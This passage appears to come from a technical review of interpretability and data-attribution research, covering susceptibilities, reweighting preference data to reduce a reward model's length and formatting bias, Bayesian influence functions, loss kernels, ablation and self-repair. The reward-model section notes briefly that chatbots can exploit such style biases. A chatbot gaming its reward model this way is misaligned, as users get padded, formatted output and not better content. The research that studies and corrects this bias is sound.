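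If every network scored exactly 0 or 1, the first and last means, 0.310 and 0.497, would correspond to 31 and 50 networks that follow Nested. These counts are rough, since even the best of Li and colleagues' networks in this sample scored about 0.91. The rise between the two means is at least 2.7 standard errors if the runs are independent, but runs that share an initialisation may not be. This doubt doesn't apply to the other dataset, where Nested disappeared completely.

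Someone who knew both rules might have thought of the almost equal strings without using susceptibilities. These strings miss equality by two, the smallest possible amount, which makes them hard for a network that counts, but many break the nesting rule early and clearly. The almost nested strings are less obvious candidates, because they miss equality by the same amount but break the nesting rule only at the end. It is hard to foresee that they would eliminate Nested altogether. This result is the best evidence in *Patterning* that susceptibilities add something to common sense. It would be stronger with a comparison group, such as networks trained on an equal number of other rare near-misses.

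The two rules agree on every string in the new training data. But the researchers used the omitted strings to sort the 30 networks by rule, which required knowing how the possible solutions differ.

### Reducing style bias in a reward model

Developers train many chatbots using a reward model, a network that scores responses to a prompt. It learns from pairs in which a person or another model has chosen one response and rejected the other. If the scores are $r^+$ for the chosen response and $r^-$ for the rejected one, the model assigns probability

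$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}}$$

to the choice, and its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69.

In open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen 56 to 63 per cent of the time. Reward models amplify this imbalance and often favour long responses, headings, lists and other formatting, whether or not the content is better. A chatbot trained to earn high scores can exploit these biases.

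Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B language model on 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork dataset. They measured its bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts that presents each correct and incorrect response in three styles, ranging from short to long with formatting. The correct response is longer or more heavily formatted on the Easy split, and the incorrect one is on the Hard split. On the Normal split, the styles match.

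The observables are the losses on the three splits, so $X$ has three rows and 74,508 columns. The target was $(2,-1,-2)$, which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. Each pair $j$ then received the weight

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(X^\dagger d\mu)_j$$

with $\alpha = 250$. The weights averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5 per cent were negative, and for these pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses. A finer target used fifteen observables, one for each split in five categories of prompt. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

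| Test | Unweighted data | Three observables | Fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, fell by 14.0 on Easy, and fell slightly on Normal. The model became less sensitive to style but no better at judging content. On chat prompts, the correction almost closed the gap between Easy and Hard, with accuracy falling from 90.5 to 65.5 per cent on Easy and rising from 29.9 to 65.9 per cent on Hard. The correction had almost no effect on code.

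It hurt performance on prompts that sound dangerous but are not, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, where the model should prefer an answer to a refusal. Accuracy on the Easy version fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard remained. Because the method gives every pair its own weight, they could find the cause of a failure and test their explanation.

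The fifteen-observable target avoided most of this harm but lowered the score more on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure the result, so it is not an independent check. RewardBench 2 uses different prompts, but it is not fully independent either, because the researchers consulted it when choosing the targets and $\alpha$.

Their closest comparison is SteerRM, which needs no retraining. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each of a model's activations with a few active features, and suppresses the features related to formatting. Its best result in the main configuration was a gain of 10.3 points on Hard, a loss of 5.5 on Easy and a gain of 1.6 overall. The fifteen-observable target gives almost the same figures (+10.2, −5.6 and +1.7). The starting models differ, so these results don't show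 which method is better. But estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, and each new target requires retraining.

The study's only simple data-selection baseline uses length alone, giving less weight to pairs with a long chosen response. In a single run, it raised Hard by 30.0 points but lowered Easy by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. Patterning looks much more precise, but the length rule was also much stronger. One standard deviation of extra length changed a pair's weight by about 2.5, more than four times the standard deviation of the patterning weights. Pairs only 0.4 standard deviations above the average length difference had negative weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune this baseline and that a weaker version might do better.

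Length does not explain most of the variation in the patterning weights. Its correlation with the three-observable weights is −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of their variance, and its correlation with the fifteen-observable weights is close to zero. It is not known how much the rest of the variation contributes to the result. Shuffling the weights among pairs with similar length differences and retraining would test this.

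Better data can reduce the bias much further. A later 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scores 97.0 per cent on Easy and 86.5 per cent on Hard. But collecting and checking that many pairs is expensive, and patterning is meant for cases where the dataset is fixed.

The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on other sizes of Gemma 2, raising Hard by 16.0 points in the 2-billion version and 13.6 in the 27-billion version. In Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, the gain was 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6. Transfer means the weights can be computed once and reused for several models. It also suggests that, within a family, the weights mainly reflect properties of the preference pairs and depend little on how a particular network is organised.

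### Useful directions and real modules

The parenthesis and reward-model experiments have no observables for parts of a network, so they cannot show whether its modules are real. The induction experiment uses attention heads, but only the token scores $v_2$ entered the training. Multiplying $X$ on the left by any rotation matrix would replace the 16 heads with 16 arbitrary mixtures of them. This would change every $u_\alpha$ but leave every $v_\alpha$ the same, so the token weights and the retrained networks would be identical. The intervention's success therefore supports a direction in the data but gives no evidence that heads, or groups of heads, are the right units.

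The experiments also go well beyond the theory. The data shifts are finite, and retraining starts from other weights and may end far from the network that supplied the susceptibilities. In the reward-model experiment, the requested first-order changes in the losses were about as large as the target of +2 on Easy and −2 on Hard, while a model that cannot tell two responses apart has a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the theory as a source of directions, and describe the usefulness of those directions for shifts this large as an empirical finding.

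Other methods could supply similar directions more cheaply. The sampler for the reward model used a distance penalty of $\gamma = 50{,}000$ with $n\beta = 300$, so the penalty outweighs the loss wherever the curvature is below about 167. If most directions are that flat, the samples spread almost equally in all of them, and to leading order

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\ell_j] \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\nabla\phi\cdot\nabla\ell_j.$$

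The right-hand side is the dot product of two gradients at the trained weights, so computing it requires no sampling. If using this dot product to weight the training data gave the same retraining results, sampling from the posterior would be unnecessary for this purpose. Whether the results would match is unclear, since the dot product did somewhat worse than the susceptibility in Hitchcock and colleagues' percolation experiment. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work that uses influence functions to remove preference pairs, but do not compare their results with it.

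A direct test of modules would need a target that changes one group of heads and leaves another alone. The researchers would compute the data change, apply it at several small strengths, and check by ablation whether only the intended group changed. They would repeat the experiment with random reweightings of the same size and with a simple rule based on the tokens. Such a contrast between heads is a weak direction, where the pseudo-inverse amplifies sampling error most. The experiment would therefore also need more accurate estimates than those that have succeeded so far.

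## Other perturbations and responses, and whether a response identifies a network's state

Susceptibilities and patterning both start from a shift in the training data. Researchers also perturb networks in other ways and record other responses, so two studies of how a network responds may measure different things.

| Method | What changes | What researchers measure | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
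| Susceptibility | the mix of training data | average excess loss, usually of one component | no |
| Bayesian influence function | the weight of one training example | average loss on another example | no |
| Ablation | a component's output | the loss or the prediction | no |
| Input noise | the numbers that represent the prompt | the network's hidden states | no |
| Weight-decay pulse | a setting of the optimiser | test loss some steps later | yes |

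### Influence between single examples

Elliott and Murfet treat the Bayesian influence function and the susceptibility as two choices of observable within one theory. Both are posterior covariances estimated with SGLD, so testing the influence function also partly tests the estimates in a response matrix.

Kreer and colleagues compared it with retraining. They trained ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, on small photographs from CIFAR-10, and estimated how each training image influences the loss on each of 10,000 test images. They then trained 100 new networks on random subsets of the training images. They predicted each test image's loss by adding up the influences of the images in a subset, and scored the predictions by their rank correlation with the new networks' actual losses.

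They ran the same test on three other methods. EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical influence function, replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix that a computer can invert. TRAK compresses each example's gradient by random projection, then corrects for curvature. GradSim is the plain dot product of two gradients, the alternative to sampling that takes less compute and was discussed in connection with the reward model.

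The Bayesian influence function scored about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with few training images and slightly worse with many. Both consistently beat TRAK and GradSim. The match with EK-FAC is good evidence because EK-FAC does not sample from a posterior.

Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds. The scores varied substantially between seeds, although the methods largely agreed within each seed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Their formula also correlates losses across test images within each subset, rather than across subsets for each test image, as is usual. If their code follows the formula, a method could score well by identifying images that are hard for every network, without predicting the effect of changing the data.

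The Bayesian influence function did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts, again 100 times. The Bayesian influence function scored 0.110, even after a wide search for good sampler settings, while EK-FAC scored 0.221 and GradSim 0.198. They attribute the low score to the sampling, and a rough calculation supports them. The distance penalty outweighed the loss wherever the curvature was below about 62, so if most directions are that flat, perfect sampling would nearly reproduce the gradient dot product. With plain SGLD at their step size, their 1,200 draws estimate a correlation no better than about 60 independent draws would. The chains also moved only the attention weights, which may account for some of the gap.

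In a separate speed comparison, sampling was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia model, which has 2.8 billion parameters, for 400 training sequences and 18 queries. Kreer and colleagues did not check sampling's accuracy there because retraining would have taken too much compute. In the one language model where they did check, the dot product was more accurate than sampling. This matters for structural inference, which relies on the same kind of sampling in language models.

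### Groups of inputs

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) used the same covariances to map inputs. Two inputs count as similar if their losses rise and fall together as the sampled weights vary.

They first trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. If the network solved the two tasks with separate weights, the posterior would split into two independent factors, so the covariance between an addition loss and a division loss would be zero. The measured covariances between tasks were close to zero, and those within a task were much larger. A UMAP plot of 10,000 inputs showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for zero divided by another number.

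A covariance of zero does not prove that the tasks use separate weights. Suppose one input has the loss $(w_1+w_2)^2$ and another has $(w_1-w_2)^2$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are sampled from independent Gaussians with equal variance. The sum and the difference are then independent, so the covariance is zero even though both losses depend on both weights. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not keep mechanisms in separate weights, and that a change of coordinates may be needed to separate them.

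Part of the separation may also come from the design, because each task had its own set of tokens. In the image experiments, noise in the final layer's weights made the losses on inputs with the same label move together. The effect was so strong that ten sampling steps on an untrained network were enough to recover the labels. Mapping the arithmetic inputs with an untrained network would show how much of the clustering arises this way.

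For images, Adam and colleagues therefore removed links between inputs with the same label. They mapped 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset using the classifier Inception-v1. An image's nearest neighbours shared a category in WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of concepts, more often than by chance. The map had almost no structure before training. During training, animals separated from objects first, then dogs formed a cluster, and then finer groups appeared.

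The map also depends on the distance penalty $\gamma$. Neighbours tended to share a colour at low values and a category at higher ones. The kernel became stable between $\gamma = 900$ and 1,500, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the correlation between two losses approaches the cosine of the angle between their gradients as $\gamma$ grows, so the kernels for large values of $\gamma$ must eventually agree. Adam and colleagues did not compare their map with one based on gradients or activations. Such a map might match WordNet equally well without any sampling.

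Another test of the kernel used a planted pattern, 1,000 training images with wrong labels. A network has to memorise such images, so small changes to its weights should disturb its loss on them more. The variance of the loss averaged 2.14 for mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others, and it ranked a mislabelled image above a normal one about 96 per cent of the time. The kernel clearly succeeded at finding unusual data, but it groups only inputs and cannot show which parts of the network handle them.

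### Ablation and self-repair

Ablation changes a network's activations and leaves its weights fixed. It is the most direct way to test what a head does, but its results can mislead because later layers sometimes compensate for the missing head. Researchers call this self-repair.

Suppose head A normally adds 2 to a token's logit, and a later head B adds 1.8 only when A's output falls below half its usual strength. Ablating A, or switching it off, lowers the logit by only 0.2, because B restores 1.8 of the 2 that was lost. Weakening A by 10 per cent also lowers the logit by 0.2, because B does not react. Someone who relied on ablation would conclude that A hardly matters, while someone who used the small change would infer A's full contribution of 2, since a 10 per cent reduction removed 0.2.

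Self-repair could therefore help explain why Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between susceptibilities and the effects of ablation on single tokens, but nobody has shown that it does. Self-repair can also affect susceptibilities, because activations in later layers still change when the sampler disturbs one head and holds the other weights fixed. If B compensated in proportion for every small drop in A's output, both methods would understate A's contribution.

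Researchers could separate these cases by reducing a head's output in steps, for example to 90, 50 and 0 per cent, and comparing the effect of each step with the susceptibilities. Repeating the experiment with the later heads' outputs held at their original values would show how much of the difference comes from compensation. Until someone runs these experiments, a disagreement between susceptibilities and ablation does not show which better describes the head's role.

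### Noise on the input

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, use the word "susceptibility" for a different quantity. They add Gaussian noise of size $\epsilon$ to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, and measure how far the network's hidden state moves. If $r_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and $r_l^{(k)}$ is the same state with the $k$-th sample of noise, their measure is

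$$\chi_l = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\|r_l^{(k)} - r_l\|}{\epsilon\,\|r_l\|}\right)^2,$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. For small $\epsilon$ and many samples, this approaches $\|J\|^2/\|r_l\|^2$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the embeddings and $\|J\|^2$ is the sum of its squared entries.

The weights stay fixed, so there is no posterior and no shift in the training data. The result describes how sensitive one trained network is to one prompt. It cannot be negative, so it has no counterpart to expression and suppression. The researchers apply the noise and observe its effect directly, so they do not use the covariance identity.

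Zhang and colleagues found that this measure depends strongly on the length of the prompt, and harder problems often have longer prompts. Some dependence on length is expected if the hidden state is an average over $T$ positions, one of the options they allow. If the noise disturbs each position independently, the squared change in the average shrinks like $1/T$. To correct for this, they fit a line relating the logarithm of the response to the logarithm of the length, and keep only the deviation from it.

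They used the corrected measure to choose examples, computed a steering direction from them, and added this vector to the hidden state while the model answered. On 500 mathematics problems, the best setting raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-8B from 82.4 to 85.6 per cent, while a random direction gave 82.6. Choosing the examples by the uncorrected response gave 83.8 per cent and correcting for length gave 84.8, a difference of only five problems, so the evidence for the correction is weak. Success here would support their measure of input sensitivity, but it would not be evidence about posterior susceptibilities.

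### Responses when training continues

Unlike these methods, Truong Xuan Khanh's *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* examines what happens when the same network continues training. Khanh treats similar responses to the same disturbance as evidence that two networks are in the same training state.

Khanh trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97. He trained a pair of networks from each random seed, differing only in weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step. He selected 114 checkpoints from ten pairs using a fixed rule based on weight norm and training loss, so the responses could not influence the selection.

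He continued training from each checkpoint in two branches. In one branch he tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and then returned it to normal, while he left the other unchanged. Both used the same batches, so any difference came from the pulse of weight decay. The response was the difference between the branches in $\log_{10}$ test loss, 500 steps after the checkpoint. He repeated this three times per checkpoint, with new batches each time.

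The share of the variation in response that comes from the checkpoint and not from the choice of batches was

$$\rho = \frac{0.1334}{0.1334 + 0.00945} = 0.934,$$

with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.894 to 0.967. One standard deviation between checkpoints corresponds to a factor of 2.3 in the effect on test loss, compared with 1.25 between repetitions. The share fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, as the differences between repetitions grew. At the shorter horizon, then, the response is a reproducible property of a checkpoint.

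Khanh then asked whether anything inside the network reveals this property. He computed fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint's weight matrices, internal representations, gradients and optimiser. Weight norm, training loss and test loss together predicted most of the variation in these descriptors, but the remaining variation still carried some information about the response. After he subtracted the averages for each pair of networks, predictions based on this remaining variation correlated at 0.33 to 0.46 with the actual deviations for pairs left out of the fitting.

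Khanh describes this as a result within a run, but each pair contains two runs, so some of the correlation may come from differences between them. The analysis also includes five pairs he had used to develop the method, so it is weaker evidence than the reproducibility result.

### Matching networks across runs

A descriptor can predict the response within each run and still fail to match checkpoints across runs. Suppose it takes the values 1, 2 and 3 at three checkpoints in each of two runs, while the responses are 1, 2 and 3 in the first run and 3, 4 and 5 in the second. The descriptor tracks the response perfectly within each run, but checkpoints from different runs with the same descriptor value respond differently. Matching can also fail when several descriptors vary widely for reasons unrelated to the response, because they then dominate the distance between checkpoints.

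To test matching, Khanh paired each checkpoint with the most similar one from a run with a different seed and weight decay. Matching on the fifteen descriptors as well as weight norm and the losses reduced the average difference in response between partners by 16.1 per cent. To find out whether the descriptors' own information was responsible, he built a placebo by keeping the part of each descriptor that weight norm and the losses predict and swapping the remainders between runs.

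The placebo worked nearly as well, with a median improvement of 12.9 per cent. Thirty per cent of the placebo runs matched or beat the real descriptors. Artificial descriptors with the same dependence on weight norm and the losses had almost the same placebo level as the real ones, while pure noise had a much lower level. Extra measurements can apparently improve the matching by helping the model use the basic quantities better, even if they add no relevant information about the response.

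To check whether the test could have detected a positive result, Khanh added an artificial signal of known strength to the descriptors. The test detected it reliably at a strength of 0.710, on a scale where the real descriptors' signal measured 0.092. He concludes that insensitivity is an unlikely explanation for the failure, but the numbers support this only for strong signals. If the weak signal he found within runs had carried over fully to other runs, the test would probably have missed it. He acknowledges that he can say nothing about signals below the detection threshold. The study therefore does not establish a match across runs, but the descriptors may still contain the information for one.

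### What this means for susceptibilities

Khanh's distinction between predicting and matching also applies to response matrices. Patterning may succeed because the responses contain a useful direction in the data, even if two networks with similar responses are organised differently. Measuring the distance between two whole response matrices would be especially risky, because the matrices could be almost identical while the networks' modules differed if one pattern common to all heads dominates, as it does in Baker and colleagues' small transformer.

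The best reply is that structural inference does not have to match networks by overall similarity. The induction circuit appeared in all four training runs, and its heads were identified from attention patterns, independently of the susceptibilities. This supports a shared division of labour for one known circuit. It does not show that the networks would respond alike if training continued, but modularity does not require that.

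Khanh also points out that susceptibilities come from sampling, so there is no independent continuation of training whose variability one could compare with the differences between checkpoints. In one sense this comparison is unnecessary, because once the network, the data and the sampler settings are fixed, the susceptibility is an average with one exact value, and only the estimate is random. Running new chains would measure that randomness. One could then compute a ratio like Khanh's, using differences between components instead of checkpoints and differences between chains instead of repetitions.

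But a high ratio would show only that the sampler's results are consistent, not that they describe what training does. The retraining experiments test that only in part, because they changed the data substantially.

Khanh's paired design would allow a closer test. Researchers could continue training from one checkpoint in two branches, one with slightly more computer code in the data, and repeat this with several batch orders. They could check whether the susceptibilities predict which heads change and whether the prediction error is small compared with the variation between repetitions. The branches would have to share as much randomness as possible, because a small shift in the data may have a much weaker effect than tripling the weight decay.

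Khanh's results are a limited guide to how such a test would turn out. They come from one small architecture, one arithmetic task and one kind of disturbance, and the fifteen descriptors are not susceptibilities. Most of them summarise a whole matrix, layer or network in one number, whereas a response matrix records how each component responds to each token. Khanh suggests describing a network by its responses to several interventions and testing whether they predict its response to a new one. A response matrix is already such a description, although its entries come from sampling. Nobody has yet tested whether it predicts a network's response to a new intervention.
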